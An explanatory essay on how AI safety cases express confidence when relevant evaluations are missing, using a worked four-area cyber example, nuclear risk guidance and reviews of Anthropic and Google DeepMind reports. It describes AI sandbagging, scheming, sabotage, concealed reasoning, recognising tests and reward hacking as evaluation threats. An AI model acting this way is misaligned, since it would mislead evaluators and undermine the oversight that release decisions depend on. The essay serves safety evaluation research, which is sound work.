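# How AI safety cases state probabilities when relevant evaluations are missing

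## Safety cases, confidence and an example with one missing test

A safety case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways. Since about 2024, researchers and a few companies have been working out how to write them for frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models at the time. The developer usually writes the case before a major decision, such as whether to release a model. A reviewer checks the case before it goes to the decision-maker, which may be a board of directors or a regulator.

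The argument in a safety case has to be about outcomes. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a safety case from a file of useful information and from a checklist of good practices, since a developer could follow every practice and still release something dangerous. Whoever writes the case must explain why the evidence is enough, and also carries the burden of proof. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

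That burden is harder to meet when the authors know that a relevant test is missing, for example because nobody has built one yet. They have no result to show, and they can't honestly leave the subject out. There are several competing answers to how they should then state their confidence, and the choice among them can determine whether a model counts as safe enough to release.

### From reactors to language models

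Safety cases began in Britain. The country set up a nuclear inspectorate after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. Safety cases were formally introduced to the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). At sites licensed under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, the Office for Nuclear Regulation still requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety.

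Before safety cases, developers assured safety by following rules about how to design the product. Buhl and colleagues link the move away from this approach to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics argued that the rules gave developers little reason to examine the safety of the whole system. The energy, petrochemical and transport industries adopted safety cases first, followed by defence, aerospace and autonomous vehicles.

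Some engineers think safety cases create false assurance. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this criticism, and also that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do. The British nuclear regulator shares part of this concern. In its 2022 guide for inspectors, *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases*, it warns that complexity alone can produce false confidence, a lesson it draws from the Haddon-Cave report on the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft.

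The method is even harder to apply to AI systems. An aircraft engineer works from a specification, so she can list the components, ask how each might fail and look for evidence on each failure. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that AI developers have no such specification of behaviour, but train a model on a simple objective and discover afterwards what it can do. A missing test is therefore a bigger problem for them than for the aircraft engineer, who can still reason from the design.

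Developers have still taken up the idea, with reservations. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By November, the company had introduced safety cases as a new process, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

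### Claims, arguments and evidence

Most published AI safety cases are built from claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is information that bears on whether a claim is true, such as test results, expert opinion, mathematical proofs and records of how the developer did the work. An argument is the reasoning that connects evidence to a claim, or narrower claims to a broader one.

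The top claim is the overall safety statement that the case is meant to support. In one of the Office for Nuclear Regulation's examples, the top claim is that a reactor is safe to restart with its graphite in its current condition and to run for a fixed number of years at normal power. Nobody can check this claim in a single step, and "safe" and "current condition" are too loose, so the people writing the case replace it with more precise subclaims. They then replace those in turn, until the statements are narrow enough for a document or a measurement to settle.

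Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, support claims with subclaims mainly in two ways. In decomposition, they split a claim into parts. For example, they argue that a model poses no cyber risk by listing the critical ways it could cause cyber harm and addressing each one. In substitution, they replace a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar that they can measure. For example, they infer that a model is bad at the real task because it fails a set of test problems. Because the list may be incomplete and the test problems may be unlike the real task, they attach a side-claim to each such step, a separate statement that the list is complete or that the test is representative. They also record defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might fail.

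An unsupported claim is easy to see on a diagram, and the regulator's guide recommends this structure partly because it can reveal gaps in a safety demonstration.

### The inability argument

An inability argument holds that a system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm, so the argument does not depend on safeguards or the model's good behaviour. Goemans and colleagues, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and what was then the UK AI Safety Institute, chose this form because it is the simplest and best understood, and because developers were already relying on it, often without spelling it out. Their template shows what the full argument would look like for cyberattacks.

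It begins with the objective that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The authors divide attacks into conventional and novel ones, and for the conventional ones they write down risk models, each combining a threat actor, a means of causing harm and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert uses the AI system to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The authors say developers should evaluate at least the easiest risk models, because a system too weak to help with those is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere.

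Evaluators can't have a novice attack a real power grid, so the next step uses proxy tasks. In the template these are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. One set covers discovering vulnerabilities and another covers exploiting them. To compare the scores with human performance, the developer estimates how well a non-expert does unaided, and how well a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier up, does. It would be worrying if a non-expert reached the apprentice's level with the model's help.

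In the evaluation, the model may attempt the proxy tasks alone or with hints from an evaluator, or human participants may attempt them with the model's help. If the results stay under the threshold in each arrangement, the developer concludes that the model can't do the proxy tasks, so it can't help the non-expert, and so this risk model is of no concern.

A low score supports that reasoning only if it reflects the model's real ability. Evaluators may have prompted the model clumsily or given it poor tools. The model may also, in principle, have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The template includes claims that rule out both kinds of problem, and a side-claim that these are the only important causes of a misleadingly low score. Goemans and colleagues give no evidence for this side-claim and explicitly leave it as an assumption, as they do the side-claim that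 they have identified every relevant aspect of the proxy tasks.

The template treats novel attacks differently because a developer may be unable to foresee them and so can't test for them. It relies instead on monitoring after release, a commitment to revise the safety case, and a procedure for taking the model offline. Feakins and colleagues object that this part links the evidence directly to the claim without arguing why the evidence is sufficient. More broadly, they argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, with test flights only confirming their safety, whereas the AI safety cases they reviewed rest mostly on the developer's failure to find a problem at the end. That seems a fair description of an inability argument, and the criticism matters most where the developer had no way to look for the problem.

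Inability arguments also stop holding as models improve. In 2024 the AI Security Institute's *Safety cases at AISI* could still treat capability evaluations as sufficient for certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, because existing models lacked the necessary abilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that by August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. It is hard to see how anyone would make a cyber inability argument for such a model. Developers of weaker models can still use inability arguments, which remain the clearest setting for studying a missing test because the whole case depends on the test results.

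The published template does not represent degrees of belief. It treats a claim as 100% true once the evidence substantiates it, which Goemans and colleagues list among the limits of their work. They suggest that assigning a probability to each claim and carrying the probabilities through the structure might give a more measured picture. This requires some care about which probability is meant.

### Three numbers that look alike

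Confidence, in what follows, is the degree of belief that a claim is true, on a scale from 0 to 1. A person with confidence 0.90 in a claim should be as willing to bet on it as on drawing a white ball from an urn of nine white balls and one black. Two other numbers often appear near it in safety documents. Here is a sentence of each kind about one imaginary model:

- The probability that this model enables an attack with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year.
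- Our confidence that the model's yearly probability of enabling such an attack is below one in ten million is 0.90.
- The model solved 20 of 200 vulnerability tasks, a success rate of 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 15%.

The probability of harm in the opening sentence is part of the claim. Buhl and colleagues use the same figures in a sketch of a safety objective, where unacceptable risk means a probability of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 fatalities. In the same sketch, they also ask the developer to explain separately how confident it is that each claim is true. A claim can therefore state a very low probability of harm and still deserve very little confidence, perhaps because the calculation behind it was shoddy.

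Combining the probability in a claim with the confidence in that claim can hide most of the risk. Suppose the developer has confidence 0.90 that the yearly probability of disaster is below one in ten million, and that the probability is one in a thousand if the claim is false. The remaining 0.10 then contributes 0.10 × 0.001, or one in ten thousand, to the overall yearly risk. That is a thousand times the figure in the claim, so nearly all of the overall risk comes from the possibility that the claim is false.

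Despite its name, the confidence interval measures neither of these things, only how precisely a sample estimates a rate. (The interval above comes from Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions.) If evaluators repeatedly drew fresh sets of 200 tasks from the same source and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true success rate on tasks from that source. With 2,000 tasks the interval would be much narrower, but it still wouldn't show whether the tasks resemble real attacks, or how the model performs on abilities the tasks don't exercise. A 95% interval therefore doesn't justify 95% confidence in the top claim that the model is safe.

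### The four-area example

The following case and all its numbers are invented. The case is simpler than any real safety case so that different ways of stating confidence can be applied to the same facts.

A developer wants to release a model and writes an inability argument about cyberattacks. The top claim, S, is that the model gives attackers no material help. The developer and its reviewers agree that four areas of attack matter, A, B, C and D, and that S is true only if the model is safe in all four, meaning that it gives attackers no material help in any of them.

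For example, A could be finding vulnerabilities in software, B writing convincing fraudulent emails and C writing malicious code. The developer has tested all three, and the model passed. The developer weighs these results along with the ordinary doubts about them, such as whether the tasks were realistic and whether the evaluators drew out the model's full abilities. It then has confidence 0.99 that the model is safe in each area.

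The example treats these three judgements as independent, meaning that learning the truth about one area would not change the confidence in another. This is generous, because abilities in a language model tend to rise together and one flaw in the testing method could spoil several results. It does keep the arithmetic short. The confidence that the model is safe in A, B and C together is the product:

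0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.970

Area D is long operations of many steps. An attacker who wants to take over an organisation's network has to get in, move from machine to machine, recover from mistakes and stay unnoticed, possibly for weeks. Everyone involved accepts that D is relevant to S, but no test for it exists. The missing test is a known gap, meaning evidence that the safety case's authors recognise as relevant to a claim but do not have. In a diagram like the one Goemans and colleagues drew, D would appear among the risk models with no proxy task or result beneath it. Because they treat claims as all-or-nothing, S would be unsubstantiated, just as if the developer had tested nothing.

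The decision-maker will approve the release only if confidence in S is at least 0.90. The developer is 0.970 confident that the model is safe in A, B and C, but S also covers D. What number, if any, should the safety case state for S?

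## What counts as a known gap in evaluation

Before the developer in the four-area example can put a number on S, it has to identify exactly what is missing in area D. Missing evidence counts as a known gap only if it is relevant to the claim, meaning that some possible result would change the developer's confidence in the claim. The lack of a poetry test is therefore not a gap in a case about cyberattacks. The developer also has to be aware of the gap, since it can't report one it hasn't noticed.

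### Bad results, weak results and dangers nobody foresaw

If the developer had tested area D and the model had completed a simulated intrusion, the developer would have an unfavourable result rather than a known gap. Its confidence in S would fall a long way, and it could add safeguards or cancel the release. With a known gap, the developer has no result to raise or lower its confidence.

Weak results are harder to tell apart from gaps, and doing so requires measuring how much evidence a result provides. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of the result if the system is dangerous, divided by its probability if the system is safe. A ratio of 1 means the result was equally likely either way, so it should not change anyone's opinion. A ratio below 1 favours safety, and a ratio above 1 favours danger. Multiplying the odds of danger before the test by this ratio gives the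 odds after it. Someone who thinks danger and safety are equally likely starts with odds of 1. A result with a ratio of 0.25 lowers those odds to one to four, which is a confidence of 0.80 that the system is safe.

A weak result has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it provides little evidence. Safety case authors may count that evidence, but they still mostly don't know whether the model is dangerous, which is what the test was meant to find out. The gap therefore remains, and it is a mistake to mark the area as tested and move on.

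A danger nobody has thought of is not a known gap, because nobody can list it. The four-area example avoids this problem by stipulating that A, B, C and D are the only areas that matter, which real analysts can't do. *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Everett and Dezfuli, 2018) argues that standard risk models systematically underestimate the probability of events such as the loss of a spacecraft's crew. The models treat the known causes of accidents as the only ones, when for a new system they may be a small fraction of the total.

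Safety engineers' term "assurance deficits" covers known gaps in evaluation. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, report that the literature on safety arguments uses this term for the residual uncertainties in a step of an argument. They also borrow a distinction between the probability of a claim and the weight of the evidence, meaning how complete the relevant evidence is. An unfavourable result lowers the probability that a system is safe, while a known gap means that the weight is low, whatever the probability.

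### Completeness uncertainty in nuclear risk assessment

Nuclear regulators wrote guidance on known gaps long before anyone wrote a safety case for a language model. A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a model that analysts use to estimate how often a reactor will have an accident such as core damage. They list the events that could start an accident, work out what else would have to fail, and add up the frequencies. If they leave something out, the total counts its risk as zero.

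*Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), known as NUREG-1855, is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance for its own staff and for the companies that run reactors. It uses the term "completeness uncertainty" for the doubt that results when an analysis leaves out contributors to risk. It separates contributors that the analysts know about but did not model from those that nobody knows about.

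Analysts may leave out a known contributor for several reasons. Sometimes no method exists for analysing it, and Drouin and colleagues accept such gaps as potential limits of the technology. A plant may have no earthquake assessment, or its operator may have chosen not to model accidents during shutdown. The analysts may have lacked resources or believed that the contribution was negligible. Experts may also disagree about how to model an effect, such as equipment ageing. Area D is most like the first case, because no test exists for it.

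Analysis cannot help with unknown contributors, so the regulator relies on safety margins, several layers of defence, and monitoring the plant after a change. For a known omission, the company can extend the model to include the missing part, or show by screening or bounding that the part is too small to affect the decision. It can also redefine the application so that the omission no longer matters. For example, if the model lacks a shutdown analysis, the company can limit a proposed change to equipment that plays no role during shutdown.

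Screening means giving a reason to drop an item altogether. The reason may be qualitative, as when analysts ignore avalanches for a plant in the middle of a desert, or quantitative. Under one criterion in the guidance, analysts may drop an initiating event that they expect less than once in 100 million years. Analysts could get around such a limit by splitting one large risk into many small ones that each fall under it, so Drouin and colleagues also cap the total. Each dropped accident sequence should contribute less than 1% of the core damage frequency for its hazard, and all the dropped sequences together should contribute less than 5%.

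Bounding means assuming the worst credible case and checking whether the plant still meets the guideline. If analysts have no detailed model of fires in one room, they can assume that any fire there destroys all the equipment and that fire suppression fails. The bound has to cover the whole range of possibilities. An analysis of pipe breaks from 8 to 24 inches wide is not a bound, because a smaller or larger break might be worse. The argument also has to be more convincing when the rest of the risk is already close to the limit.

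Neither technique works for the four-area example. The developer can't screen out D, since everyone has agreed that D matters. In the worst case, the model does give attackers material help in D, which makes S false. Bounding works for the fire because the analysts can still multiply the worst outcome by the frequency of fires, which may be low, but S has no such factor. The developer could still redefine the application and claim less, perhaps by releasing the model without the tools that long operations need.

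The nuclear guidance is stricter than current AI practice in one respect. A company must estimate the size of a gap that might be significant, even if the regulator has endorsed no standard for modelling the missing item. In that case, the company can submit a conservative or bounding estimate as an input to the decision.

### When nobody ran a test

The simplest known gap is a test that nobody ran. One example comes from a 2025 safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. According to the safety case, a model would need both great stealth and some situational awareness to do this, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have enough of either. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as how it is deployed and overseen.

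In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) objected, among many other things, that the safety case's tests of situational awareness covered only single sessions. A deployed model with persistent memory might piece together a picture of its surroundings over many sessions, which these tests could not detect. The reviewers recommended adding tests of memory and of multi-session use.

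No score from a single session can fill this gap. This kind of gap is easy to describe once someone has noticed it, but authors can more easily overlook a gap when a result appears to cover it.

### When the test was too small or too easy

Suppose a developer sends a model n prompts that invite harmful answers, and none of its answers are harmful. How reassuring this clean result is depends on how often a dangerous model would produce it by luck.

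Let p be the harm rate of a dangerous model, meaning the share of such prompts that draw a harmful answer from it, and let q be the lower rate of an acceptably safe model. The chance that the dangerous model gets through one prompt without harm is 1 − p. If the prompts are independent trials, its chance of getting through all n is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The same reasoning applies to the safe model with q, so:

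likelihood ratio of a clean result = [(1 − p) / (1 − q)]ⁿ

In the July preprint *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) uses this formula to define an "evidential ceiling", the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds of danger within a fixed testing budget. For a fixed set of prompts, a clean result is the most reassuring one possible, so the formula also gives the most reassurance that the set can provide. Rescoring or regrouping the same answers can't raise that maximum.

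The table applies the formula to 520 prompts, the number in AdvBench, a widely used set. Kaur assumes the safe model's harm rate is half the dangerous model's. The last column shows the resulting confidence of someone who started at 0.50.

| Harm rate if dangerous | Harm rate if safe | Chance of a clean result if dangerous | Chance of a clean result if safe | Likelihood ratio | Confidence in safety afterwards |
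|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.5% | 7.4% | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 59.4% | 77.1% | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 94.9% | 97.4% | 0.97 | 0.51 |

If a dangerous model's harm rate is 0.001, it is more likely to pass the 520-prompt test than fail it, so a clean result raises confidence that the model is safe only from 0.50 to 0.56. At a rate of 0.01, a clean result on the same prompts is strong evidence of safety, because a dangerous model would almost certainly have given at least one harmful answer. Even a single harmful answer would then favour the safer hypothesis, since the dangerous model should produce about five and the safe one between two and three.

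A developer needs a clean result on 458 prompts to cut the odds of danger tenfold if the harm rate is 0.01, on 4,602 if it is 0.001, and on 46,049 if it is 0.0001. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. If 100,000 prompts is the most anyone can run, a clean result can't halve the odds for harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000. For such harms, she recommends looking for a different kind of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks. These harm rates are assumptions, and Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger is that rare.

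The hypotheses are slightly different for an inability argument. The safe model in the table does harm half as often as the dangerous one, whereas a truly incapable model would never do it, so q would be zero. With 520 prompts and a dangerous rate of 0.001, the ratio is then 0.59, which is better than 0.77 but still weak. Kaur writes that a clean result has a ratio of about 1 for this question, whatever the number of prompts. This is too strong if taken literally, because even a rare success should eventually appear with enough prompts. It is a fair approximation when the harm is so rare that nobody can run that many.

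As Kaur says, all of this assumes independent trials. Real test sets often contain many variants of a few templates, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the next. If prompts come in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, a standard correction shrinks 520 prompts to the equivalent of about 153 independent ones. Kaur accepts putting that number into the formula only as a rough shortcut. Doing so raises the ratio in the table's top row from 0.07 to 0.46, which removes most of the evidence's strength. Similarly, an expert who sends a hundred probes and adapts each one to the last answer has completed only one trial.

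A single trial can be strong evidence if it separates dangerous models from safe ones. If an expert attack succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, one failed attack gives a likelihood ratio (dangerous to safe) of 0.10 / 0.90, or about 0.11. If the attack succeeds against 90% of both, a failure is equally likely for either kind and isn't evidence of safety. Dangerous models also pass a test that is too easy, so adding more prompts of the same sort doesn't help.

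If the tasks in a test of ability are too easy, a model that solves nearly all of them may be slightly or vastly better than the test can measure. A current example is *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page where the research organisation METR tracks new models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which the model should succeed half the time. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the page, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

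The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reported that only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. None takes longer than 30 hours, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), and the limited range of tasks often leaves estimates uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. METR thinks the suite could still pick out a model much more capable than the known leaders. But a developer using it for area D, where an operation may last for weeks, would learn little about a model that had already reached the end of the scale.

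### When the test measured a proxy

More prompts or longer tasks don't help if the test measures the wrong thing. Goemans and colleagues' template, for example, depends on the side-claim that capture-the-flag challenges represent real attacks. When nobody has evidence for such a side-claim, there is a known gap between the test and the real ability, even if the test result is beyond dispute.

The review of Google DeepMind's case shows how much support a claim can lose at this step. Barrett and colleagues weighed the test results using confirmation theory, the study of how far evidence supports a claim. For each claim, they considered whether the results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false, a comparison that a likelihood ratio expresses as a number. They looked at whether the tasks tested the ability in question, whether the model really did poorly on them, and whether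 poor performance would carry over to deployment. They then chose a verdict on a five-step scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

The results gave moderate confirmation that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not robustly show top human-level stealth on the tasks Google DeepMind designed. The reviewers found only weak confirmation that the model lacks such stealth in ways that matter for deployment. For situational awareness, support was also moderate for the claim about the tasks and weak for the claim about the ability. The inability argument needs the two claims that have only weak support.

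Test results may not predict how a system behaves once deployed. Evaluators mainly tested the base model on its own, while a deployed system may include tools, memory and software that coordinates many steps. Google DeepMind acknowledged that the stealth tests might not generalise to sabotage of code or research, because the tests used very different scenarios.

These verdicts are judgements by reviewers who set out to show that the system was not safe, and only two of the six did this part of the work. They published no likelihood ratios in the main text because the inputs would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. They said the outputs of the exercise "were not directly useful", although they valued having to examine the evidence from several angles. They also could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had meant it only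 as research. The drop from moderate to weak is still informative, because the same people applied the same scale to the same results and only the claim changed.

Kaur tried to measure directly how much tests differ from real use. She compared the text of two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries, and found the test prompts at least three times as similar to one another as to the queries. She acknowledges that this evidence is limited because the queries came from ordinary users. Attackers' requests might look much more like the test prompts, but she knew of no large public collection of them to check. Without some assumption that links the tests to real use, a test that finds no harm puts no upper limit on the rate of harm in real use.

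### When the model may have recognised the test

Even a large, realistic test can mislead if the model notices that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behaves differently as a result. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews research finding that frontier models, when asked, can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use well above chance. If a model may have suspected a test, the developer still lacks a result for how it behaves when it suspects nothing.

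An evaluation can make a model look safer or less safe than it is. A model may behave well because it is being tested, as *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains, or behave badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. In an inability argument, the main worry is sandbagging.

Kaur's framework can express how much this matters. To learn how often a procedure catches a dangerous model, she recommends running it on a reference model that is known to have the dangerous ability. Suppose it catches the reference model 90% of the time and wrongly flags a safe model 10% of the time. One clean run then has a ratio of 0.11, which takes someone from confidence 0.50 to 0.90. Now suppose that the model under review, if dangerous, would recognise the test half the time and then always behave. The procedure would catch it only 45% of the time, the ratio would rise to 0.55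 / 0.90, or 0.61, and confidence would reach only 0.62. The developer would still report 0.90, because it measured the procedure on a reference model that wasn't hiding anything. (These recognition figures are invented, and a real developer would rarely know them.)

Researchers have not settled how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour in practice. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* summarises several experiments on this. In one, artificially raising or lowering a model's awareness of a test shifted its safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the shift varied between models. In another, inserting or removing remarks about being tested in the written reasoning of open-weight models had small effects at most. A third suggested that what models learn about evaluations in training may make them behave more safely even when they never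 mention a test.

Researchers use "evaluation awareness" to refer to several things. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), evaluators counted how often models mentioned being tested without any prompting, and separately checked whether models could tell tests from deployment when asked. Neither measurement shows whether the model would have acted differently if it had not suspected a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, concludes that safety claims from benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness was measured. A safety case that reports only "no evaluation awareness detected" may therefore leave most of the gap unaddressed.

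Better test design may not remove the problem either. The AISI researchers note that many of the risks they test for arise only in high-stakes tasks that probably nobody uses models for yet, so a model given such a task could reasonably guess that it is being evaluated. A simulated takeover of a company's network would be one of these tasks. Even if someone built a test for area D, the developer might not be able to fully trust the result.

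### Why the evidence is missing

Two safety cases can lack the same test result and still deserve different levels of confidence. One developer might skip an available test for area D because it ran out of time before release. Another might decide not to run the full test after seeing worrying signs in early trials. Neither has a result for D, but the second developer's decision is evidence about its model.

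The likelihood ratio applies to a missing result just as it does to a reported one. A developer is equally likely to run out of time whether its model is dangerous or safe, so a result missing for that reason has a ratio of 1 and should not change a reviewer's estimate. Suppose instead that a developer tends to skip tests it expects to fail, and would omit the result 60% of the time if the model were dangerous and 20% of the time if it were safe. The ratio is then 3, and a reviewer who began with a 0.50 probability that the model is safe should lower it to 0.25. Reviewers rarely know these percentages, but developers have commercial incentives to avoid bad news, so an unexplained missing result should count somewhat against the safety case.

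A gap can be informative even when everyone has acted in good faith. METR says it has limited capacity and may skip some releases. In early September 2026, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon. METR also promises to publish an estimate for any public model once it has one it considers reliable, which should reassure readers that it isn't hiding unwelcome numbers. But reliable estimates are hard to produce for models whose abilities exceed what the task suite can measure. A missing time horizon could therefore be slightly more likely for a very capable model than for a weak one, a pattern statisticians call "missing not at random".

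Safety case authors can make their reasons for leaving out an evaluation easier to check. Drouin and colleagues require analysts to document the basis for every item they screen out of a reactor model. Kaur suggests that developers register their harm categories, sampling plans and decision criteria before any deployment decision. A reviewer could then distinguish tests the developer dropped from tests it never planned. Registration wouldn't expose a developer that foresaw a bad result and left the test out of the plan, but the developer would have to make that choice early, when it knows less about the model.

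In the four-area example, the developer has no result for D because nobody has built a test. The result would be missing whether the model was dangerous or safe, so its absence has a likelihood ratio of 1. A reviewer therefore has no reason to count it against the model, but the developer also has no basis for giving D the 0.99 that testing justified for A, B and C.

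## Verbal risk ratings in developers' reports

The developer in the four-area example has no basis for a number in area D. Developers of real models are often in the same position, and they mostly use words instead. They rate a risk "very low" or "low", describe the missing evidence elsewhere in the same document, and leave readers to work out whether it affected the rating.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published four documents between October 2025 and August 2026 that illustrate this. Each is structured much like a safety case, with a top-level claim about catastrophic risk. The gaps Anthropic admitted became more serious over that period, but the ratings barely changed until the last document.

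### The pilot report of October 2025

In its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic (2025) judged that there was a "very low but not negligible" risk of its Claude Opus 4 model contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative, such as quietly spoiling safety research or planting a flaw in important code.

The rating rested on three claims. Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work. It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on such tasks. It was also unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across interactions. The first two claims are inability arguments.

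Some of the evidence on concealment came from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must complete an ordinary task while secretly carrying out a harmful one. When Opus 4 wrote out its reasoning before acting, it was completely unable to avoid mentioning the harmful task, which made it easy to catch. Anthropic said it lacked high confidence in this result and in two related tests, because better prompting could plausibly raise the model's scores noticeably. But light fine-tuning of slightly earlier models on similar tasks had made no practical difference, which supported the result.

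Anthropic also described its confidence in words. It was "moderately confident" that Opus 4 had neither consistent dangerous goals nor the skills for complex sabotage, and "reasonably confident" in the overall assessment. The overall conclusion can deserve more confidence than the claims beneath it, because a model may need both dangerous goals and the ability to hide them to do serious harm. If confidence in each of the two claims is 0.80 and the claims are independent, the chance that both are false is 0.20 × 0.20, or 0.04. But a model that had deceived its evaluators could make both claims false at once, and the chance might then be close to 0.20. Anthropic thought such deception very unlikely, and its wording doesn't show how much it allowed for it.

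It said it gave no number because its staff did not understand the routes to harm well enough to agree on a precise probability.

METR examined Anthropic's sabotage risk report before publication and had access to unpublished evidence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) graded each objection by its effect on the report's main conclusion. A minor issue was very unlikely to change the conclusion, a significant issue added real uncertainty without changing it, and a critical issue was likely to change it. An earlier draft of the review had 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version had 9 minor issues, 3 significant ones and no critical ones. The minor and significant issues decreased partly because Anthropic had revised its text.

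The reviewers' main disagreement was about concealment. They thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that never appeared in its written thoughts. This slightly reduced their confidence in the conclusion, but they still agreed with it. They also asked Anthropic to identify the critical evidence, meaning evidence that would change the conclusion if it turned out differently. Knowing which evidence was critical would be more useful than the rating to a reader trying to judge a missing test.

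METR agreed in the executive summary of its review that the risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 was "low", and later in the review that the risk from internal use of Opus 4 was "very low". Nothing in the review suggests that the reviewers meant two different levels. Ten months later, newspapers reported on a change from one of these phrases to the other.

### Four ratings in February 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of February covered four kinds of catastrophic risk and gave each its own rating:

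| Risk | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Help with novel chemical or biological weapons | Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty |

The rating for novel weapons includes both the level of risk and how unsure Anthropic was about it, so a reader can at least see that the evidence was incomplete. The other ratings don't include any measure of uncertainty, so they would look the same however much evidence supported them. Anthropic then summarised all four risks as "low", a word it had just used to distinguish novel weapons from the rest.

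Anthropic was more willing to use numbers for harm than for likelihood. It was most concerned about sabotage that would cause a "very large increase" in the chance of a global catastrophe. A footnote gave an increase of 50% or more as an example, but no footnote explained what "very low" meant.

Only the rating for automated research had no qualification. The worry is that AI systems could accelerate technical progress, including progress in AI itself, beyond anyone's ability to manage it. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low because its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. But the model had reached the top of the scale on most of the relevant tests. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic therefore relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff members.

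The opinions of sixteen informed people are a substitute for a missing measurement. They may well be right about what a model can do in their own workplace, but they share an employer, similar experience of the model and probably similar blind spots. In May 2026, METR found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, although the risk could still have been very low all along. The least hedged of the four phrases rested on some of the weakest evidence, which shows how a verbal rating can hide a gap in evaluation.

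Anthropic published a separate sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in February, again rating the risk "very low but not negligible". METR reviewed the report in March and objected to the weight Anthropic placed on its alignment assessment, the set of tests and audits used to look for dangerous goals. A clean result is weaker evidence if the model can recognise the tests.

### "Very low, but higher" in April 2026

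Claude Mythos Preview was a much larger step up in ability than Anthropic's previous releases. In its *Alignment Risk Update*, published on 7 April 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from the model acting against its developer's intentions as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

Anthropic disclosed finding errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing the model. It did not think these errors posed significant risks at the model's level of ability, but it conceded that the same rigour would not be enough for more capable models. Its argument that new models would probably behave like earlier ones now deserved less weight. Experiments in which small changes to training had not readily produced subtle or coherent misbehaviour had also become less relevant, because they had used Claude Sonnet 4, a much weaker model.

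One of the gaps concerned a check on training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. Anthropic looked for tasks that rewarded cheating and found and fixed numerous faults. But it had not quantified how well the check worked, and it knew the check had missed some faulty tasks, because the model had trained on them. The number of faults found is little help in estimating the number missed unless someone also measures how often the check catches a fault.

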